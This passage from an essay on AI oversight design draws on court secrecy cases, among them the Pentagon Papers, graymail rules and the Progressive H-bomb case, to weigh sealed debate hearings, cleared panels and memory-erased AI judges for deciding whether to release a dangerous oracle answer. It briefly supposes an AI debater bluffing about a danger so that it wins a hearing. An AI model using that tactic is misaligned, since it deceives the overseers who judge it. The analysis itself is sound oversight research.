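John Prados, an analyst at the National Security Archive, checked all 11 claims against the documents and found almost no substance in the claims. In his commentary in the Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*, he points out that the four volumes on negotiations had never leaked. Nearly all the CIA officers named in the papers were publicly known chiefs such as Allen Dulles, and the only undercover officer had already left the agency. The SEATO plans dated from 1961, and the government soon published them in full in its own edition of the papers. That edition's censors cut the footnote on Soviet weapons in one place but left an identical one in another.

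Griswold later came to a similar view. Sims quotes him admitting that there was "probably not adequate ground for an injunction" and calling the whole episode "a tempest in a teapot". But Griswold blamed the courts for rushing. He thought that with more time, the two sides might have compared their copies and found that the newspapers had nothing dangerous. The litigation took only sixteen days, according to *The Pentagon Papers Case* (Rudenstine, 1991). Sims disagrees with Griswold and argues that the judges gave the government every reasonable opportunity to prove its case. The *Times* had reported on its first day of coverage that it lacked the section on secret diplomacy, so the best reply to the first item on the list was already public.

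Sims dismisses many of the claims on the list but thinks a few had substance. Ellsberg himself had held back the four volumes on negotiations because he feared that publishing them would harm the peace talks. The first item on the list may therefore have been the best founded, but nobody tested its prediction because the volumes stayed secret until after the war.

The seal also made the weak claims harder to challenge. The two sides exchanged their secret briefs shortly before the hearing and had no chance to reply in writing. Outside experts could not see the claims.

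An earlier closed session shows that one well-informed person can rebut a claim of danger. Bagdikian, who attended as an editor of the *Post*, recalls in *The Cynicism of Secrecy* that a government lawyer dramatically took out some pages in Judge David Bazelon's office and said that publishing them would leave the country vulnerable to Soviet attack. The dispute, according to Sims, was over the text of a radio message that the United States had intercepted in 1964. George Wilson, the *Post*'s Pentagon correspondent, who was in the room, showed that a Senate committee had already published the message word for word. The government then argued that the time marked on the message might reveal how quickly Americans had decoded it, but the *Post* had not printed any of those times.

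In a closed AI debate, the debater arguing for release would have to take Wilson's role. It has probably read far more than he had, which partly makes up for excluding outsiders. But it may not know about a locksmith's unpublished test that showed years ago that the tool jams, and the locksmith can't correct claims about the tool because he won't hear the debate.

The government's edition of the papers also shows how partial release can point readers to the sensitive passages. Senator Mike Gravel had already released an edition containing many of the passages that the censors removed, and the National Security Archive places the two side by side so that readers can see what the government wanted to hide. Similarly, if the organisers release an oracle's answer with a page blacked out, an attacker can ask another AI model the same question and study whatever fills the gap. A rewritten answer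 with no visible gap would give the attacker less help.

### Graymail

The government chose to bring the Pentagon Papers case. In a criminal trial, the defendant may be the one who threatens to reveal secrets. A former spy on trial, for instance, may insist on discussing secret operations that have little to do with the charge, in the hope that prosecutors will drop the case to protect them. Lawyers call this graymail. Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) explains how it works:

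1. The defendant must give advance notice of any secret information he expects to reveal. If he doesn't, the judge may bar him from using it.
2. The judge decides which of it is relevant, in a closed hearing if the Attorney General certifies that a public one might reveal secrets.
3. The government may offer a substitute, such as a version with deletions, a summary, or a statement admitting the facts that the secret would tend to prove.
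4. The judge accepts the substitute only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge may then dismiss the charges, decide an issue against the government or exclude testimony.

Under the fifth rule, the judge can't overrule the government's decision that something is secret, but the government may lose the case by insisting on secrecy.

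A debater arguing against release could use graymail too. It might announce that it is about to explain how to build the burglar's tool, and the alarmed organisers might stop the hearing and withhold the answer. The debater would then win even if it had no tool to describe.

Advance notice would help here. The debater could first submit the details to a single official, who would decide which of them the judge needed and would notice if there were none. The official would learn the danger, but the judge might not have to. The debate could also use substitutes for the details. The judge might hear only that a cheap tool opens the locks in ten seconds, or the debater for release might admit this.

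The Act also lets the government appeal before a secret is disclosed, and courts hear such appeals quickly. An appeal during a trial must be argued within four days and decided within four days of the argument. A release hearing needs a similar pause for appeal before the judge hears how to make the tool.

The rule that penalizes the government for keeping evidence secret is harder to copy. If a prosecution fails because the government won't reveal its evidence, one defendant may go free, but if the case against releasing an answer fails because a debater won't reveal the danger, several million households may have locks that any burglar can open. It would be safer to take points from a debater who refuses to explain a claimed danger than to release the answer automatically.

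### "Country A"

Sometimes the judge or jury has to see the secret itself. Under the silent witness rule, a witness refers to secret evidence without saying it aloud. The jury, judge and lawyers have the full document in front of them, and the witness mentions only a page and line, or uses a code such as "Country A" that the public has no key to.

In *United States v. Rosen* (Ellis, 2007), a federal judge considered how widely the rule could be used. The government had accused two men of conspiring to obtain and pass on defence secrets. It wanted to use the rule for all the classified evidence in the trial, with codes that changed from one alleged act to the next, so that Monaco might be Country A for one act and Country B for another. When lawyers played secret parts of a recording, jurors would listen through headphones while the public heard static.

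Ellis refused. The jury had to decide whether the information was damaging, and a lawyer could hardly dispute the damage while calling the information "the fact on page 10 about Country A's activities in Country B". The changing codes would confuse the jurors. Telling them to keep the evidence secret would also suggest that it deserved to be secret, which was one of the questions they had to decide. Ellis doubted that anyone could enforce such an instruction after the trial. Since the government was willing to show the evidence to jurors without security clearances, he found it hard to believe that all of it needed such strict protection.

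The problem with the instruction applies directly to an AI debate. If the organisers seal only the hearings that worry them, the judge can infer from the seal that the answer is probably dangerous. In a later case described by the Congressional Research Service, an appeals court was less troubled by this kind of inference and allowed CIA witnesses to testify behind screens, provided that the judge told the jury not to infer guilt from the security measures. The organisers could avoid the problem more reliably by sealing every release hearing, including decoys.

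Later in 2007 the government made a much smaller request. Ellis heard eleven days of argument behind closed doors, then allowed the silent witness rule under four conditions in his second opinion in *United States v. Rosen* (2007). There must be an overriding reason for secrecy, the secrecy must go no further than necessary, there must be no reasonable alternative, and the defendants must be able to defend themselves substantially as well as in an open trial. The government had originally asked to use the rule for 36 documents and more than 18 minutes of recordings. Ellis approved it for 4 minutes and 6 seconds, about 1.6% of the more than four hours of recordings.

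Even these few minutes might not stay secret. Ellis noted that lawyers could ask a witness about his job in open court. If he said he worked on policy towards a particular country, the public could probably guess that it was Country A.

Organisers who want to publish most of a debate could replace the maker's name and the measurements on page 31 with codes, leaving the argument readable. But if the debaters discuss at length how "Part X" causes the tool to jam, a locksmith will soon work out what Part X is. The codes also hide nothing from the judge.

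Courts also limit what one side can keep secret from the other. In a terrorism case, prosecutors showed the jury a full document but gave the defendant a redacted version. The Congressional Research Service reports that an appeals court ruled this unconstitutional but upheld the conviction because the error was harmless. A release hearing should likewise let both debaters see everything the judge sees, or the debater arguing for release can't answer the case against it.

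### What sealing costs

According to Ellis, holding trials in public makes witnesses less likely to lie, judges less likely to favour one side, and prosecutors less likely to abuse their power. It also lets the public see that the result is fair. An AI debater doesn't care about public disgrace, but the people who choose the judges and decide which answers are heard may care a great deal.

Secret hearings also produce poor precedents. The legal scholar David Currie concluded that the Pentagon Papers decision added nothing of interest to legal doctrine, because none of the opinions revealed what the papers contained. According to a memorandum by Justice Blackmun, which Kobrick reprints, Justice White had already thought it impractical for courts to decide such cases when they couldn't describe the crucial material in their opinions.

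Justice Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Sims argues that this standard is almost impossible to apply without knowing which feared harms failed to meet it, and the secret brief gives 11 examples. If the organisers of AI debates never explain their decisions, judges will have to decide each case without past decisions to guide them, and two judges might treat the same kind of danger differently without anyone noticing.

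For AI debates, the most important drawback of secrecy may be losing the record needed to measure how accurate the judges are. With the earlier illustrative figures and a 20% chance that the answer is dangerous, a hearing can be worthwhile if the judge is right 90% of the time, but at 80% the hearing is worse than withholding the answer, even if nothing ever leaks. Organisers who destroy every transcript may never find out whether their judge is accurate enough to justify a hearing.

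An auditor would need to review about 140 hearings to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within five percentage points. The worst mistakes are releases of dangerous answers, which can happen only in hearings about dangerous answers. If one hearing in ten is about a dangerous answer, the auditor would need about 1,400 hearings to find 140 such hearings.

Events outside the courtroom will reveal some of the mistakes. Burglaries, for example, may make it obvious that a judge was wrong to release the answer about locks. But only someone who rereads the case can discover that a judge was wrong to withhold a safe answer. Over time the organisers would hear about judges who were too lenient but almost never about those who were too strict.

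### Ways to check a sealed hearing

Delayed release would let outsiders check old verdicts once the danger had passed. The lock transcript could be published after the company had replaced the last vulnerable cylinder. Within three years of the release of Griswold's brief, lawyers defending a magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb cited it to show that the government had changed its account of the Pentagon Papers. But a fixed delay does not reliably match how long the danger lasts. Five years may be far too long to withhold a transcript about a software flaw that everyone has repaired, while a way to make a disease more deadly may stay dangerous for much longer.

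The organisers could publish a hash of the sealed transcript on the day of the verdict, as Google did for its secret circuits. When the transcript came out years later, anyone could use the hash to check that it had not been altered. The organisers should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can work out a short transcript by testing guesses against the hash.

For hearings that must stay secret longer, one auditor could keep a sealed copy, but the auditor might also leak. Suppose the auditor has a 1% chance of leaking any dangerous case they read, and the organisers can tolerate a 4% chance of a leak. An auditor who reads every case uses a quarter of that allowance. An auditor who reads a random tenth of the cases adds only 0.1 percentage points on average, and the judges still don't know which verdicts the auditor will check. However, the organisers must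 keep every transcript until the auditor has chosen which ones to read, and the public has to take the auditor's word for what the transcripts contain.

A published summary would do more for precedents. Ellis issued a public opinion explaining the legal principles and a separate sealed order applying them to the evidence. After the lock hearing, the organisers could announce that they withhold answers when a cheap tool could defeat a widely used product and the maker can't repair it within a year. The lock company would probably recognise its case, and so might a burglar who knew what the company had asked. Publishing a single yearly summary of all hearings would make it harder to match a principle to a question, but only if there were many hearings.

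None of these checks works well for an idea that will still be dangerous in fifty years. If the organisers destroy the transcript, nobody can review the verdict, and if they keep it, they have to guard it for as long as the idea is dangerous.

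## Cleared judges

Even if the organisers burn the transcript of the lock hearing, the judge will still remember how to make the burglar's tool, so the organisers must be careful whom they tell. Governments handle this problem with security clearances. A cleared judge is one whom the organisers have vetted and legally bound to secrecy before the hearing begins.

### What clearance does

The American system has four parts. Investigators check a candidate's background for warning signs, such as heavy debts or past dishonesty. The candidate signs a secrecy agreement. Officials then share only the secrets the person needs for a particular task, a rule known as need to know. Finally, anyone who reveals a secret may go to prison. In a talk that MPR (1979) recorded, the magazine editor Erwin Knoll paraphrased a secret letter about nuclear weapons. He said the penalty for doing so was no longer death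 but ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

A judge in a release hearing would need to stay bound by the agreement after the job ends, because the lock tool will work for as long as the locks are on people's doors. *News and Notes* (2015) describes a similar commitment made by a physicist named Ford, who worked on the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s and much later wrote a book about it. He had signed contracts that governed his behaviour both while he worked for the government and afterwards.

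Sharing secrets only with people who need to know them limits how much any one person can give away. *Keeping Government Secrets* (Reagan, 2013), a guide for federal judges, describes an extra layer of protection for sensitive intelligence that restricts each secret to its own small group of people. Organisers of release hearings could copy this, so that a judge cleared for the lock case learns nothing about a hearing on a virus.

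Clearance mainly guards against deliberate leaks. The background check should exclude some people who would sell the tool, and the threat of prison should deter others. Clearance is much less useful against carelessness. For example, a locksmith who judges the case may alert her neighbours just by changing the locks on her own house the following week.

Clearance also doesn't show whether a judge is competent. An accountant with a clean record may not know whether the tool would jam. Even a judge who has never revealed the secret still knows it, and could use it or let it slip decades later.

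### Who needs clearance in an American court

The Chief Justice of the United States issues security procedures for criminal cases that involve secret information. According to Reagan, these procedures set very different rules for different people in the courtroom.

| Person | Needs clearance? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court justices and other federal judges with life tenure | No | They may pass secrets only to cleared people who need them for official work, though they may still instruct a jury. |
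| Magistrate judges, law clerks and other court staff | Yes | The court gives access to as few of them as possible. |
| Jurors | No | The judge may warn them not to reveal what they learn. |
| Defence lawyers | Generally yes | The court may forbid them to tell their own clients. |

Judges and jurors need no security clearance, unlike the others in the case. This makes sense because the government carries out the checks and is also a party to the case. If it could refuse clearance to a judge or juror, it could influence who decides whether it wins.

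Even vetting the staff caused a dispute in *United States v. Michael Lynn Smith*, in which the government accused an army major from a secret unit of illegally obtaining $60,000 worth of weapons. The government wanted to investigate the judge's law clerks and secretaries before they handled any secret papers. The trial judge issued an order protecting the information but did not accept all of the government's terms. According to Reagan, an appeals court held in 1990 that such investigations do not violate the separation of powers.

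Getting a clearance is awkward for private defence lawyers too. Applicants normally need a government agency or a cleared contractor to employ them, but ClearanceJobs explains that the Classified Information Procedures Act makes an exception for defence lawyers. When Donald Trump faced trial in Florida, the judge told his lawyers to start the process by contacting the Department of Justice, which was prosecuting him.

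The procedures guard against carelessness better than the clearance itself. A security officer looks after the safe and checks the room before each closed session. Nobody may discuss the secrets on an ordinary telephone or type them into an ordinary computer. A release hearing would probably gain more from these rules than from a stricter background check.

Organisers should be slower to copy the rule for jurors. Courts accept the risk of telling secrets to unvetted jurors because a defendant has a right to a jury, but no one has a comparable right when the judges are assessing an oracle's answer.

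### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 an American court had to decide whether a magazine article was too dangerous to publish, and the article's editors refused the security clearances they needed to hear the whole case against it. *The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its editor, Knoll, believed that secrecy about nuclear weapons protected officials from awkward questions more than it protected the country. A congressman had asked the Department of Energy why it was buying more plutonium and was told, according to MPR's recording, that his questions were secret.

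Knoll and his managing editor asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to find out how secret the workings of the hydrogen bomb really were. Morland had no clearance and little scientific training. He spent six months reading public sources, touring weapons plants and interviewing people, then wrote an article explaining how the bomb worked.

The magazine sent the department a copy in February and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued. The local judge withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who temporarily banned publication on 9 March.

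Warren held one public hearing and one closed hearing. To attend the closed one, the editors and Morland would have had to accept clearances and sign secrecy agreements. They declined because an agreement would have let the government control what they wrote afterwards, including the article. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended without them, but could not tell their clients what they heard.

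All the evidence came in sworn written statements, and the most important ones were secret. The Secretaries of State and Defense warned on the government's behalf that the article would help more countries acquire hydrogen bombs. The physicist Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, swore that its main ideas had not appeared in public and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of extracts from the statements, quotes another government witness who began by admitting to being "not trained as a scientist".

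The physicist Theodore Postol swore on the magazine's behalf that any competent physicist could work out the same ideas from an encyclopedia article. But the defence had nobody who had designed such weapons until Ray Kidder, a designer from one of the government's own laboratories, unexpectedly came forward.

So eminent physicists contradicted one another before a judge who had not studied the subject. The Federation of American Scientists suggested appointing a panel of experts to advise him. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, rejected this because it "would merely proliferate the opinions of experts arrayed on both sides". He also decided not to have the witnesses questioned in court, though questioning them might have shown him exactly where they disagreed.

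On 26 March Warren made a last attempt at a settlement, proposing that five cleared mediators discuss with the two sides which passages to cut and report back in ten days. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously refused, saying their right to publish was not negotiable. Warren then banned the article until a full trial. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

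Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time in building a hydrogen bomb by steering it away from dead ends. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many talented scientists. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked an idea that now seems elementary, and that nobody noticed for about a year. In Bostrom's terms, Warren worried more about idea and attention hazards than about data hazards. Knoll later boasted that he could state the disputed ideas in about twenty words without technical terms. He meant this as proof that they were harmless, but Warren would have taken it as evidence that they were dangerous.

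Warren based his decision on what he called a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, the country would lose some freedom of the press, which it could later restore. If he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war. The illustrative figures for release hearings reflect the same judgement, since they set the harm of a mistaken release at twenty times the benefit of a correct one. But Warren never said how likely he thought nuclear war was. If any chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome justifies a ban, the debater against release can win every case by naming such an outcome.

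### How the case collapsed

The ban also stopped Knoll from discussing the article or confirming what other people published. A reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* spent a week in public libraries and wrote his own article about the bomb. Knoll told his audience he was not allowed to say whether the reporter's article was accurate.

Then a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found government reports on weapon design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government conceded that one of them revealed all the ideas it had called the essential secret, and that a competent scientist who had read that report would learn nothing significant from Morland's article. The government had declassified the report by mistake, and the public had been able to read it for years.

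The magazine asked Warren to lift the ban. He refused in June, reasoning that a clerical error did not make a secret public. His opinion was also secret, and Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* notes that the defendants were not allowed to read it.

Meanwhile, the government had been revealing information through its arguments. In April scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, complaining that the government's sworn statements had in effect confirmed that Morland's account was broadly right. They said nobody could have established this from public sources. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. A physicist at a weapons laboratory, unaware that the letter was now secret, had already forwarded it to Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about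 nuclear weapons as a hobby. The physicist presumably had a clearance, but it did not prevent this mistake.

In August Hansen wrote to another senator, explaining how much he had worked out for himself, and sent copies to newspapers. One of them published his letter on 16 September. The government gave up, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case in a brief order on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. A month later it printed corrections that the case had helped Morland make, since he based them partly on Hansen's letter and one of the reports from Los Alamos.

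It is hard to say who was right about the danger. Historians disagree about whether any new country has built a hydrogen bomb since 1979, and none is known to have needed Morland's help. But the case shows how a hearing about secret information can spread it. The information came out through the government's public statements, its badly kept library and the curiosity the lawsuit aroused. No cleared lawyer seems to have leaked anything from the closed session.

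### When one side cannot see the evidence

The editors' lawyers could attack the secret evidence, but they could not ask Morland where he had found a particular fact. If Bethe swore that an idea had never appeared in print, Morland was the person most likely to know where it had appeared. Kidder helped because he could answer the government's experts from his own knowledge, but he had volunteered, and the magazine could hardly have known to look for him.

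In an AI debate, the lock company is in the editors' position, not the debaters, who can both see everything. The company asked the question and wants the answer, but nobody will tell it what the hearing is about. Suppose that years ago, for an unrelated reason, it replaced the cylinders from the faulty machine in most large buildings. This would greatly reduce the danger, but the debater for release may not know about it, and the company has no reason to mention it.

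American courts have tried several ways of making up for a missing party. Reagan describes a defendant who said that Israeli secret police had tortured him into confessing. The judge heard a little evidence about the officers' credibility without the defence present, then deliberately interpreted it against the government. In another case, appeals judges read a secret file as the defendant's lawyers would have, looking for anything that would have helped him.

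In a release hearing, weighting the decision in favour of release would be too risky. Asking judges to imagine the company's case is safer but does not give them facts that only the company knows.

A better option is to bring in a cleared outsider. In *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016), FISCR, the appeals court for secret surveillance cases, appointed an outside lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, to help with a question from the lower surveillance court. The court decided which secret papers he needed and told its clerk to give him access. A release hearing could clear one engineer from the lock company in the same way. The company would then have someone at the hearing who could mention the replaced cylinders, and one more person would know about the tool. If the company has to repair the locks, that engineer would probably have to learn about the tool anyway.

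### How many judges?

Several judges are usually more accurate than one, but any of them might leak. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the gain in accuracy in 1785. If each of three judges has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 34% of cases and exactly two in another 44%, so the majority is right 78% of the time.

If each judge also has a 1% chance of leaking, a larger panel is more accurate but more likely to leak. The last column below shows the value of a hearing, using the earlier formula and illustrative figures and assuming a 10% chance that the answer is dangerous. Withholding the answer without a hearing has a value of zero.

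| Judges | Majority is right | At least one leaks | Value of the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 3 | 78% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 84% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 9 | 90% | 9% | 2.7 |

The hearing is worthwhile with three judges but not with one. Increasing the panel from five to nine adds only 0.4, and eleven judges are worse than nine. Since all the inputs are guesses, five would be a reasonable choice even here.

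If the chance of danger is 20%, a panel of any size is worse than withholding the answer, because the harm from leaks outweighs the benefit of extra accuracy. Better vetting could change that. If it cut each judge's chance of leaking tenfold, to 0.1%, a hearing with nine judges would be worth about 2.5. Requiring six of the nine votes for release would raise that to about 4.1, because it would let through far fewer dangerous answers, though it would also block more safe ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much clearance reduces leaks, so a tenfold reduction may be too optimistic.

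The calculation also assumes the judges make their mistakes independently, which may be especially unlikely for cleared judges. They often come from the same few laboratories and agencies, where they learned the same things from the same people. Suppose they all share a misconception in one case out of five, and each then has only a 30% chance of being right. In the other four cases, each has an 80% chance. A single judge is still right 70% of the time, but adding judges improves the panel's accuracy less than before.

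| Judges | Majority is right, independent mistakes | Majority is right, shared misconception | Value of the hearing with the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | −0.1 |

With nine judges, the hearing is now slightly worse than withholding the answer. Extra judges help when mistakes are random, because the others can outvote a judge who slips. But when most of the judges share a false belief, they outvote anyone who knows better. A panel of nine gets only 10% of those cases right, compared with 30% for a single judge. Each additional judge is also as likely to leak as before.

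Organisers who can clear only a few people should therefore choose them from different backgrounds. A locksmith, a metallurgist and a retired burglary detective would probably share fewer misconceptions than three locksmiths. The detective might also know whether burglars use sophisticated tools when they can kick in a door.

### Closed circles

A panel's members may also start to think alike because they can talk only to one another. Knoll complained that secrecy had left decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group that outsiders could not question. The federal judge Royce Lamberth told a conference that courts were "far too deferential" when officials claimed that something had to stay secret, according to emptywheel, a blog about national security.

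Researchers who work to prevent catastrophic pandemics have argued about the same problem in more detail. Those in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, often avoid discussing specific threats in case they give someone a harmful idea. Critics within the movement say this has damaged its thinking. They say junior researchers defer to senior ones without hearing their reasons. Senior researchers also disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, so newcomers can't learn a consistent rule, and correcting a newcomer's mistake may mean revealing dangerous information.

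One researcher described a "gospel" of a few approved ideas. Newcomers kept asking whether the researcher would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, as though there were nothing else to do. The critics also complained that one funder, Open Philanthropy, effectively controlled who could enter the community. In their view, its staff were more cautious than other experts and too busy to explain their judgements. A professor sympathetic to the movement could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem without discussing its nature.

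The person in charge of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, which advises donors, replied that fear of spreading dangerous information was only one cause of the field's silence. Writing things up also takes time, and organisations worry about their public image and offending future donors. On this view, organisations could be much less secretive without revealing anything dangerous, because many subjects are harmless to discuss, such as how to maintain the international norm against biological weapons. Others, including Lewis and colleagues, argue that too much caution is a safer mistake than too little.

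The critics are a handful of insiders, several of them anonymous, and they offer impressions of how people think rather than measurements. The reply accepts that the field is opaque and mainly disputes the cause. But the worry applies readily to release hearings. A cleared panel cannot consult colleagues, publish its reasoning or learn from outside criticism, so if it starts with a mistaken view about locks, it may keep that view for years.

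Clearance may also attract cautious people. The editors of *The Progressive* refused it because they wanted to publish, and a scientist who wants to write freely about her own field may refuse for the same reason. The experts who accept will tend to be those who mind secrecy least. Once on the panel, they can expect blame for releasing a dangerous answer but hardly any for withholding a safe one, because nobody will see it.

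An overly cautious panel would lose much of the benefit of holding hearings. With a 10% chance of danger, a panel that blocks 98% of dangerous answers and releases 80% of safe ones is worth 6.8 before counting leaks. If it releases only 30% of the safe ones, its value falls to 2.3, and the hearing is worth holding only if the chance of a leak is below 6%.

Decoy hearings can detect this, because the organisers already know that the answers are harmless. If a judge keeps voting to withhold those answers, the organisers know the judge is too strict. To catch judges who are too lenient, they could include some old dangers that people have since fixed. The test works only if the judges cannot recognise the decoys, and a convincing decoy needs a debater who can make a harmless answer look frightening.

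### Who chooses the judges?

The oracle's developer usually gains when an answer is released. It may charge for answers, and customers will not pay for long if the oracle keeps refusing. If the developer also chooses the judges, it can pick experts who tend to approve release, without bribing anyone or telling them how to vote.

Giving the choice to a government security agency creates the opposite problem. Officials rarely get into trouble for keeping something secret, and secrecy can spare them embarrassment. Knoll described a US Navy plan to store up to 1,200 nuclear warheads a mile and a half from the main runway of Honolulu's airport. Residents wanted to know what would happen if an aircraft crashed at the storage site. The Navy replied that it couldn't discuss the question for reasons of national security, and a federal judge agreed.

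Warren's unsuccessful mediation plan is a useful model. Each side would have named two senior weapons scientists and two people from the media. Warren would have chosen two of each and added a respected lawyer or retired judge to lead the panel. Neither side could have filled the panel with its friends, and everyone on it would have needed a clearance.

In a release hearing, it is unclear who would make the second set of nominations. The debater against release is an AI system, and if the developer built it, its nominations hardly count as independent. The answer might harm millions of householders, but they don't know the hearing is taking place. A regulator or a consumer organisation could nominate on their behalf. An insurer that pays for burglaries might do it even better, because it loses money if a dangerous answer gets out.

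The organisers could then let the developer and the other side each reject some candidates. Suppose there are ten cleared experts, of whom three would release almost anything, three would release almost nothing, and four judge each case on its merits. If the organisers draw a panel of three at random, there is a 37% chance that one of the extreme groups will have a majority. If each side can first reject three candidates, they will remove the six extreme ones, and any panel drawn from the remaining four will judge the case on its merits.

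Whoever grants the clearances can also affect who sits on the panel, since a nominee who fails the check cannot serve. American courts have tried to limit a similar conflict. Reagan notes that the security officer comes from the Department of Justice but must serve the court "in a neutral capacity". In the trial of John Poindexter, an admiral involved in the Iran–Contra affair, government security officers reviewed the documents his lawyers wanted to use without telling the prosecutors which ones they were. The people who vet judges for release hearings could likewise report only whether a candidate passed, and they should not work for the developer.

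Rejecting candidates works only if both sides know how the judges tend to vote. A developer that takes part in every hearing will soon learn this, but a consumer group that has attended only one will have to guess. The organisers would have to give both sides the judges' voting records, with the details of the cases removed, and pay the judges the same whatever they decide.

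## Machine judges whose memory can be erased

Even the most discreet human judge with a security clearance will remember a dangerous answer after the verdict, but an AI judge's memory of a hearing is a set of files that somebody can delete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions this as an advantage of AI auditors over human ones when countries inspect each other's AI projects. Nobody seems to have held a release hearing before such a judge, but researchers have described most of the parts it would need.

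### A hearing inside a sealed computer

The lock hearing could run like this:

1. The organisers choose a judge model, write its instructions and fix a short list of verdicts, such as "release", "withhold" and "release only to the lock company".
2. They start fresh copies of the judge and both debaters on a computer with no network connection, and load the oracle's answer.
3. The debaters argue the case in full, with every measurement. The judge can ask for any detail and reason in writing.
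4. The judge picks a verdict from the list. Nothing else leaves the computer.
5. The computer deletes the transcript, the judge's notes and reasoning, and the working memory of all three models.

The debaters have to be inside the computer too, because the debater against release knows as much about the tool as the judge does.

This design doesn't limit what the judge sees, so it avoids the weaknesses of partial disclosure. It lowers the chance of a leak but doesn't make the judge more accurate, so it is still better to withhold the most suspicious answers without debating them.

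*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar limit on outgoing information for verifying treaties. One country would write a program that reads everything going into and out of another country's AI models. The second country would check that the program could send back only a tiny amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". An isolated international committee could then inspect the cases marked "not permitted". In a release hearing, that last step would again expose people to the danger.

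### Answers that nobody reads

The idea of erasing dangerous arguments before anyone sees them dates to at least 2020, when *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* suggested it for the strategies of hostile oracles. In that plan, the player who receives the oracles' advice is at first a program, because training takes millions of games, and people play only later. For a subject such as virus design, researchers could stop before people take part. The paper makes this suggestion tentatively and gives no method for erasing the strategies.

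Armstrong and O'Rourke had already used erasure for another purpose. Their counterfactual oracle receives a reward of *I* × *S*, where *S* measures the answer's accuracy and *I* is 1 if the system hides the answer from everyone and 0 if people read it.

That rule removes a motive to manipulate people, whereas an erasable judge is meant to keep knowledge from them. A counterfactual oracle with no such motive could still give the lock company page 31. But the oracle's scoring method could help organisers test a judge without reading the cases it decides.

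### Arrow's paradox

Economists have studied a problem similar to the judge's. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an American agent who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay for names it can't check, and once it has checked them it has no reason to pay. Likewise, a judge can't weigh a danger without hearing about it, and can't choose to forget it afterwards.

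The problem would go away if buyers could forget whatever they read but didn't buy. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market around this idea, with 725 research papers for sale and 110 questions to answer. An AI buyer posts a question, and AI vendors reply with complete passages and their prices. The buyer reads the passages and pays for the useful ones, and the rest are erased from its memory. Buyers who could read before paying produced better answers than buyers who saw only details such as titles.

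The buyers often chose more sensibly when they first wrote out a debate between two characters, one who wanted the best information and one who hated to overspend. An AI judge might benefit from doing the same before giving its verdict.

The later paper *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) adds layers of forgetting. A buyer can inspect information that helps it decide which other information to buy, and each decision can depend only on what the buyer has bought. In release hearings, an AI model could similarly hear the whole case, give a human judge the few facts needed for the verdict, and forget the rest.

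The comparison with a market fails after the verdict. A buyer who pays keeps the information, but nobody should keep the argument about the locks, whatever the judge decides. This makes it simpler to keep information from leaking out of a hearing than out of a sale. However, the organisers of a hearing may never learn whether the verdict was right, whereas a buyer usually learns whether the purchase was any good.

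### Making sure the machine forgets

Rahaman and colleagues assumed that whoever ran the market would enforce the forgetting, but a computer's owner could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun propose using a trusted execution environment, a locked part of a processor whose contents even the owner isn't supposed to be able to read. They cite tests in which running AI models this way on recent Nvidia chips reduced performance by no more than 7%.

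The hardware can also issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) sums up this guarantee as Output = Program(Input). For the lock hearing, the certificate would show that the agreed judge gave the verdict on the agreed case and that nobody had altered it, but not that the verdict was right.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies such hardware to deals between inventors and investors. Its example is John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, revealed his design and then waited decades for his reward. In the proposed scheme, Harrison's AI agent would show the clock to the king's agent inside the protected hardware, which would delete the whole session if the two failed to agree on a price.

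Researchers have broken into hardware of this kind, for example by timing its operations. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to steal it. If each break-in has a probability *p* of being detected, and each conspirator pays a penalty *C* if any of them is caught, the secret is safe only if its value to the thieves is at most

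*k*[1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*]*C* / (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

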